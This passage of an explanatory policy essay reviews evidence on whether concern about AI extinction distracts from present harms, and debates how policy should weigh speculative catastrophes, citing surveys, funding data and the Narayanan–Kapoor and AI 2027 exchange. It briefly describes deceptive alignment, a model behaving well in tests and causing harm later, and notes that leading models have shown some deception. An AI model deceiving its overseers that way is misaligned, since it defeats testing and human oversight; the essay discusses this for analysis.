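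The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
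| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests will produce a few apparent effects by chance. Researchers therefore raise each p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect) and usually treat a result as significant only if the raised value is below 0.05.

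If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the figures for those risks should be negative, but only one of the seven is. In the first study, the headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, which is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to be a good reason for dismissing the result. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger third study did not replicate it. The difference there was +0.11, with an adjusted p-value of 0.67. The unadjusted figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 points doesn't fit the later data.

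The third study did not exactly repeat the second, however. It included no Britons, who had made up half of the second sample, and its participants rated every statement about immediate risks rather than one chosen at random. The drop could therefore be specific to British readers or to particular statements, though chance is the simplest explanation.

The impact ratings are also hard to take literally. Participants in the third study thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same, as if a catastrophe for humanity mattered about as much as biased software. They probably used the upper part of the scale for anything that sounded bad, and the scale may be too blunt to detect a modest shift in priorities.

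A more basic problem with using ratings to test for distraction is that attention is limited, but a participant can give both extinction and job loss a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes and asked whether they would support a petition for responsible AI development, but they evaluated the distraction hypothesis using only the ratings.

Five headlines are also a small amount of exposure. By February 2024, all participants, including those in the group that read nothing, had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. The experiments can show how a few more headlines affect people who have already seen many, but not how the coverage as a whole affected them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, counts the experiments only as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves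 open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### A weak competitor for public concern

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between warnings about AI to find out which would make someone sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

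Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The ranking is less certain than it looks because each theme had only three messages. One sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the overall result for the mental health theme, and a better sentence about extinction might have raised the result for existential risk.

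Still, if extinction is this unpersuasive, it's hard to see how it could have taken much of the public's concern away from jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, even after the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that people linked to chatbots. (They warn that search data are volatile and easily swayed by the news.)

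None of this tests distraction directly, since everyone saw a mixture of messages. To test it directly, researchers would have to show one group only the jobs message and another group the jobs message with one about extinction, then see whether the jobs message worked less well in the second group.

Trippenbach and colleagues undertook the study because they themselves worry about catastrophe. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children first, reasoning that if governments respond with safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, the same rules can later help to prevent disasters. This almost reverses the distraction hypothesis, since concern about present harms would serve the cause of people who fear extinction. The strategy may not work, as they acknowledge, because a government could respond to a suicide linked to a chatbot with only an age limit.

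The paper by Trippenbach and colleagues also contains a reason not to rely too heavily on studies of the public. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper cites research suggesting that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. If that is true of AI, the best experiments on distraction have studied the public, whose distraction has the least effect on policy.

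### What safety researchers work on

Researchers are closer to policy because governments ask them for advice. If fear of extinction dominated AI safety research, most of the field's papers should be about extinction or closely related risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) checked this against the published literature.

They searched two large databases of academic work, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers about AI with a word beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They also followed up the references in 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 candidates, which they narrowed to 383. They kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

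Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a program misclassifying images because some training examples have the wrong labels. Lack of monitoring came second, and includes research on why a model gave a particular answer. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour". Their examples are an agent that lets people correct it and an agent that can rewrite its own code, which are the closest on the list to the machines people fear.

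The search term "robust" explains some of this. Machine learning has a very large literature on robustness, including robustness to noisy data, so a search for the word is bound to find papers about noise. The term doesn't explain the whole result, because the second stage of selection would have removed papers unrelated to safety. Still, a search for only "safe" and "align" might have put the eight risks in a different order.

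The choice of databases biases the sample in the same direction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people who fear extinction publish much of their thinking. They acknowledge this and ask readers to be cautious. They want a broader conception of safety because they found that peer-reviewed safety research is mostly about present systems. Their review is good evidence for that finding, but it can't show what the field as a whole works on.

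Safety research on present systems could be practical and still ignore most of the harms that critics think people are neglecting. Snoswell and others are concerned about discrimination, exploited workers and lost jobs. Better methods for handling bad data might help a program recognise skin cancer in more patients, but they would not stop a bank from deliberately refusing loans to people who should get them.

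The search is also limited because it ended on 1 November 2023, about seven months after the open letter that called for a pause. Academic papers take months to write and review, so most of the 383 must have been under way before concern about extinction became prominent. To find out whether that concern changed the field, someone would have to run the search again and compare the results.

More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, asking them to choose from a list of 24 the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They didn't agree on much. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality had 21.6% each.

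Judging by that result, the profession doesn't seem preoccupied with extinction, although a five-year horizon would discourage some people from choosing more distant dangers. The result also doesn't show what these experts would have said if nobody had ever raised the subject of extinction.

### Two camps that seldom publish together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 search terms for safety, such as "reward hacking", or 102 for ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

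Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. Scores run from 0 for papers with only ethics terms to 1 for papers with only safety terms. On this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and just 609 mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers.

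Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among people with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure would be roughly half if camp had no effect on the choice of co-authors. Some of the separation is therefore real, and it didn't appear when they shuffled the labels at random.

The 83.1% figure is easy to misread, though, because it may provide little information about authors who had used the vocabulary of both sides. These mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. Those two percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation contains only two kinds of author, which suggests that it either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them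 to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two camps, which they take as a sign that the connection depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from the way scientists collaborate in general, with a few prolific people working with many others.

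Sorting by keyword can misclassify papers. A paper that matches a single term counts as pure, whatever else it contains. Ethics researchers often write about "transparency" where safety researchers write about "interpretability", and both are trying to understand opaque models, so two papers on nearly the same problem can end up in opposite camps. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers, and they accept that a different classification could give different results. Bristow and colleagues consider the division into Ethics and Alignment itself a false binary.

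Even if the separation is as deep as it looks, it isn't evidence of diversion. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean heart surgery is taking doctors away from skin disease. To show diversion, one would need to find researchers who moved from one field to the other. Someone who published on biased hiring in 2020 and only on reward hacking by 2025 might be an example, depending on why she changed topics. Roytburg and Miller's data contain names and dates, so somebody could count such moves in both directions. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as a source of tension between the camps but decline to judge whether it is right.

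If anything, strong separation might be slight evidence against diversion, because two groups that recruit from different departments and apply to different funders have fewer opportunities to take people or money from each other. They would compete most for people who could have joined either one, such as students.

### How a field recruits

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary undergraduate who studies computer science and cares about the ethical consequences of the technology. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds online forums about the future of AI. Eventually she takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads papers from those forums in her spare time.

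Ahmed and colleagues use her to introduce what they call the AI safety epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They say the community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Its members then take its ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

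Concern about extinction could plausibly draw people away from present harms in this way. The student began with a general interest in ethics, and with different books and friends she might have studied discrimination instead. But she might also have gone to work on advertising software and stopped thinking about harm. Ahmed and colleagues say they don't examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study can't show whether that community lost the recruits that AI safety gained.

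*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also describes the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022. His company, FTX, went bankrupt that November, and the fund dissolved. This might have served as a natural experiment. If the fund's grants had been drawing staff away from work on present harms, recruitment for that work should have become a little easier afterwards. But any such effect would be hard to measure, because ChatGPT was released the same month and changed the market for AI researchers of every kind.

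### Who pays for what

Funders now spend a great deal of money on preventing AI catastrophes. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November) puts 2025 grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at $409 million and projects $1 billion for 2026. Funding through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may rise from $60 million to $200 million. Funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $35 million to $64 million.

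These figures are rough. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion allocation is also for catastrophic risks, which may not all involve AI. But Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out some large AI grants. Also, not all the money in the bulletin is for preventing extinction. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people among its priorities.

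The largest recent commitment to addressing present harms is smaller and also funds broader work on AI. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) reports that ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas including labour, democracy, education, security and the arts. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025. The first round of grants totalled $18 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

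Funding is unequal, but that alone doesn't mean concern about extinction has diverted money from present harms. Funding for present harms appears to have grown since that concern took off. An earlier project on the ethics and governance of AI, run by MIT and Harvard, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, and the $500 million pledge followed two years later. The two pledges may overlap, and the money may not all have been paid.

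Individual grants show the same pattern. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Ford gave it another $1.33 million over three years. One grantee can't represent a whole field, but the crudest version of the hypothesis predicts that funding for organisations of this kind would collapse immediately, and it didn't.

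Whether concern about extinction drew money away from AI's present harms also depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how the movement began with a small group of private donors and grew through close ties with wealthy ones. If these donors had not paid for work on AI catastrophes, they might have bought more mosquito nets, since Coefficient Giving also supports the Against Malaria Foundation. In that case, the extinction debate may have diverted money from malaria prevention rather than from work on the present harms of AI.

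Diversion would be easier to detect among foundations that pay for both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation, one of the ten behind Humanity AI, also supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to reduce the risks of AI. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for these meetings of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These sums are tiny next to Humanity AI's $500 million, but a researcher could follow the budgets of such foundations over ten years and ask their staff which applications they rejected to make room for others.

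Funding for work on extinction risk can also draw researchers away from present harms, even when donors would never have spent the money on those harms. A billion dollars pays for a lot of fellowships, careers advice and salaries, and the supply of people who can do research on AI is limited. Coefficient Giving, for example, offers grants for training and mentorship programmes. A graduate who could have studied either welfare algorithms or deceptive agents may choose the field with more jobs. This seems the most plausible form of the distraction hypothesis for research, but no study discussed here has tested it.

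### What governments have had time for

Campos and Schiff think that AI ethics has had "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention. They write that government documents on AI strategy almost always include long sections on ethical implications. Many of those documents date from before 2023, when few officials talked about extinction, so present harms got attention first.

Governments' first responses to the new concern differed. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Concern about extinction does not seem to have pushed other issues aside in these measures.

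Britain's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after Biden's order, looked more like what the critics had feared. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they were not dismissing bias or job losses but thought that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies then do the work, but otherwise the explanation is an evasion. Judging it would require examining what those bodies did.

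Lists of topics are poor evidence of how much attention a harm receives. An executive order can discuss discrimination at length without adding investigators to the agency that handles complaints. A later president can also revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. A bill is easy to introduce and may never come to a vote. A summit agenda is slightly better evidence because time at a summit is limited, but it covers only two days.

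The people who make the strongest claims about governments have described influence on policy without measuring whether it drew attention away from present harms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads the study by Ahmed and colleagues as showing that a relatively small community has outsized sway over policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented social, economic and environmental harms in a "visibility gap". Roytburg and Miller think that the academic divide has carried over into official reports, some of which concentrate on technical control and neglect bias. These claims may all be right, but to show distraction, one would also have to show that officials would have paid more attention to those harms if the small community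 had kept quiet. They might instead have paid no attention to AI at all.

### The version that failed and the ones left over

Researchers have directly tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms shortly afterwards, which is a narrow version of the distraction hypothesis. The results count against this version, and anyone who still believes it would need to explain why the effect is so hard to find.

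The claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms matters more for policy when it is about the people who decide how time and money are spent, and nobody has properly tested that form of it. The grants and government documents make it hard to believe that work on present harms has collapsed. That work may still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, or it may have grown faster, if alarm about extinction made foundations and ministers take AI more seriously in general.

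Better tests could follow individual researchers from paper to paper, or compare regulators who were given new duties on extreme risks with similar regulators who were not. Staffing would be particularly informative, because an investigator who moves to a new unit is no longer available to the old one. A similar test could check whether the companies in the critics' original example, which cut their trust and safety teams while hiring safety researchers, used the money from the cuts to pay for the hiring.

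Without waiting for such a study, a minister can ask how many people in her department's AI safety unit used to work on discrimination or consumer fraud, and whether anyone replaced them.

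## Should policy prepare for severe harms that may never happen?

A minister has to decide how many of her staff should prepare for disasters that have never happened. No misaligned AI has yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is and whether that likelihood can even be estimated. If likelihood decides what policy covers, policy will exclude this danger until the evidence improves. But governments don't treat every danger that way, since they pay for flood barriers and vaccine stocks that they hope never to need.

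### Asteroids and nuclear war

The fullest case for giving such a catastrophe low priority is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades and with people still in control of it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

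"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, so the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurements resolved. Nuclear war isn't a speculative risk in this sense. If an analyst puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, further observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty, because the outcome depends on future events that nobody can know in advance.

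Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe resembles the asteroid because it depends on assumptions that research can check. One is that people would give great power to a machine that takes orders too literally. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more power. A cleverer system might behave well in tests and cause harm later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

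They also distrust any numerical estimate of the danger. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe, so the published probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policy are just as uncertain, since a restriction meant to prevent catastrophe might make one more likely. They think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

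What they want instead is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They sort the measures into four groups and expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and capacity, for instance through research on risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers;
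- preparing for trouble directly, with early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI more widely, through competition and open models that anyone can download.

The last group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. The opposite approach, nonproliferation, limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because it concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure. If many products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Compromise is hard because each approach can worsen the danger the other is meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

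### "Sufficiently uncertain" is not "safe"

The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It disputes six of their claims, two of which concern speculative risk and delay. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises AI 2027 as a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years. Prospect's own objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

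First, the AI Futures Project argues that the distinction between speculative and other risks is unsound, because forecasters also disagree sharply about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters gave tenfold different estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The nuclear estimate could also change a great deal depending on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader, Xi Jinping, plans to invade Taiwan soon. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree.

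It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. This is a good objection to leaving out one risk but not another because reliable probabilities are lacking. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that societies have seen new technology damage trust before, which makes the worry better supported but still doesn't supply a probability.

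The reply then argues that even if the distinction is sound, setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that most things usually don't change very quickly, and doubted the worst scenarios even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argues that someone who is very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain there was none.

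Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan now for whatever follows the world they describe, because people will be better placed to do so once that world arrives. The AI Futures Project expects what follows to come much sooner than they do, but argues that preparing would be worthwhile even if it were decades away. People now wish that earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics. Preparation is less useful the further off a problem is, because the problem is harder to foresee and the effort may fail, but it still has some value if the problem is severe enough and will affect people's children.

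These arguments are stronger against a policy of doing nothing than against Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal. The AI Futures Project says it inferred their advice to neglect speculative risks, since they don't explicitly recommend this. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research on risks and for early warning systems, which is roughly how astronomers responded to the asteroid. That comparison offers limited reassurance, though, because astronomers had seven years' notice, and much of the disagreement is about whether harms from AI would come with that much warning.

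### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) thinks scientists often forget a simple principle of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was arguing partly against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger so confidently, though he doesn't claim they were wrong about it.

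His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours against going ahead. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

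That gap supports both sides of the argument about probabilities. Estimates from within one organisation differed by a factor of a thousand, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers because of spreads like that. But NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and it would have done better to listen to the engineers, who gave the higher estimate of risk. Price says decision-makers usually have to work with imprecise and contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers had an advantage that AI researchers lack, since they had designed the part that failed and knew what cold could do to it.

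Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI, with about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The number is hard to apply because AI has no unit as clear as a flight. Nobody knows whether the limit should hold for each year, each new model or the whole future of the technology, and the answer makes an enormous difference to how strict the limit is.

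Price also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if a tiny chance of a huge loss always counts, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. The second answer won't persuade someone who thinks those probabilities are meaningless.

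Price quotes a passage from the philosopher Heather Douglas that may offer a better answer. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price uses the passage to show that the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. But that also depends on the measure under discussion. Paying researchers to look for a danger is like a hospital test, because little is lost if they find nothing. Banning a kind of AI model is more like a conviction, because it takes away people's freedom and the benefits they might have had. A small chance of disaster can therefore justify the research without justifying the ban, and Price's principle is consistent with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

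### An invented example

The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much depends on the assumed probability. A government has €50 million to spend on AI over the next ten years and is considering three options.

An appeals office would help people whom software has wrongly refused a job or a benefit. It is certain to prevent €200 million in harm.

A *catastrophe unit* would work only on preventing one disaster, in which AI agents disable the power grid for weeks and cause €100 billion of harm. It would cut the chance of that disaster by a tenth.

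An *incident inspectorate* would make companies report serious failures of any kind and would investigate those failures. It would prevent €150 million of everyday harm and cut the chance of the disaster by a twenty-fifth.

The expected benefit of the catastrophe unit is the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the harm and by the share of the danger that the unit removes. If the chance is 1%, the expected benefit is 0.01 × €100 billion × 0.1, or €100 million. The table gives expected benefits in millions of euros, before subtracting the cost.

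| Assumed chance of the disaster within ten years | Appeals office | Catastrophe unit | Incident inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 154 |
| 1% | 200 | 100 | 190 |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 230 |
| 5% | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 550 |

The catastrophe unit ranks above the appeals office only if the chance of catastrophe is greater than 2%. Two ministers who agree on everything else will therefore choose differently if one puts that chance at 1% and the other at 5%, and both will have good reasons.

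The choice also depends on guesses about how well the catastrophe unit works and how much harm the disaster would do. If the unit removes only a hundredth of the danger, it doesn't become a better choice than the appeals office until the chance of disaster reaches 20%. If the unit backfires, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic restrictions would, a higher chance of disaster makes it a worse choice. If instead the disaster would do a thousand times as much harm, the unit becomes the better choice at a chance of 1 in 50,000, which few people could distinguish from zero.

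The appeals office and the inspectorate are worth their cost at any probability of disaster, including zero. The catastrophe unit is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.5%. The inspectorate is never the worst of the three, which makes it attractive to a government that can't agree on the probability. But it is the best only between 1.25% and 2.5%. A minister who is confident that the probability is 10% would see it as a compromise that gives up €450 million of protection. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures of this kind "no regret" policies, which is a slight overstatement because the money could have been spent on something else.

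AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to calculations like this one. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects how some people rank them. Multiplying even a 1% chance by the lives of virtually endless future generations produces a number that no present concern can match. The arithmetic looks neutral but favours whatever is easiest to count. The table, for instance, values the appeals office at €200 million, as if being wrongly refused a benefit were only a loss of money. Someone who thinks people have a right to a fair decision wouldn't accept that a gain elsewhere makes up for violating that right.

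Loi and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating very powerful AI as inevitable. The left-hand column of the table similarly presents the chance of disaster as a fixed fact about the world, though it depends partly on which systems companies build and which ones governments allow. If a government banned AI agents from operating the power grid, for example, that column would have to change.

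But their criticism of endless future generations doesn't affect Price's argument, which compares the seven people on *Challenger* with the eight billion alive now. Caring about people alive today doesn't require a theory about the distant future. AlgorithmWatch also leaves room for severe risks in its own programme. It calls for "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", along with assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights and investigations of harm in particular places. Loi and colleagues don't say how much of a budget those guardrails should get, which would be hard to decide without some judgement about how likely the dangers are.

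### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

The example assumes that everyday harm and catastrophe are separate. Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. Most discussion concerns *decisive* risk, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a superintelligence taking over the world. *Accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

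She compares the second kind to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. In her account, it would happen in four stages. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as an error in one AI system. It then spreads to other systems that depend on that one. Next, it grows, either because each system builds on the faulty output of the last or because the effects feed back on themselves. Finally, the whole network passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

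Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. In it, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones haven't appeared on the same scale. Critics of alignment already worry about each of these harms, none of which requires a machine with goals of its own. Together, they could leave a society unable to cope with a shock it would once have survived.

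If she is right, policy on present harms also affects existential risk. An appeals office that keeps people's trust in public institutions might slightly reduce the chance of collapse, in which case the table undervalues it. Loi and colleagues outline a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy until society can't cooperate against threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI. They admit that their broader claim, that researchers neglect such paths, needs empirical work.

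The same doubts apply to accumulative risk as to decisive risk. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. No one has a record of past cases from which to calculate the odds, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition this risk may be speculative too. They say their priorities roughly match hers, but they doubt that the accumulated harms would be existential. Also, if any harm can contribute to collapse, every department can describe its work as preventing extinction, and the label no longer helps anyone set priorities. The case for acting on discrimination or fraud doesn't depend on accumulative risk, since those harms are bad enough already.

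### What the two sides agreed on

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor devoted part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a "middle ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find. Two months later, they and three AI 2027 authors published eleven points of agreement, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had drafted. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) traces the list to a workshop that July, where some of the group spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

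Their forecasts differ mainly in the longer term. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All of them agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if that happened within a decade. The three AI 2027 authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

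The joint statement published in the magazine Asterisk covers much of what a cautious government would want. It says that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test their systems during and after training. Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and hire enough experts to follow the industry. No current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. The statement also says it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret. These measures resemble the incident inspectorate more than either of its rivals, in that people who disagree about the probability of severe harm can all support them.

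In the statement, both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, even for current systems, and that research on it deserves investment. They also agree that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. AI 2027 has the same view of weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, making alignment extremely important. A government that accepts the whole list can therefore postpone settling this disagreement for a while, though nobody knows how long.

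The statement included a shared expectation that AI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI. That expectation already looks outdated. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They found much to criticise but accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

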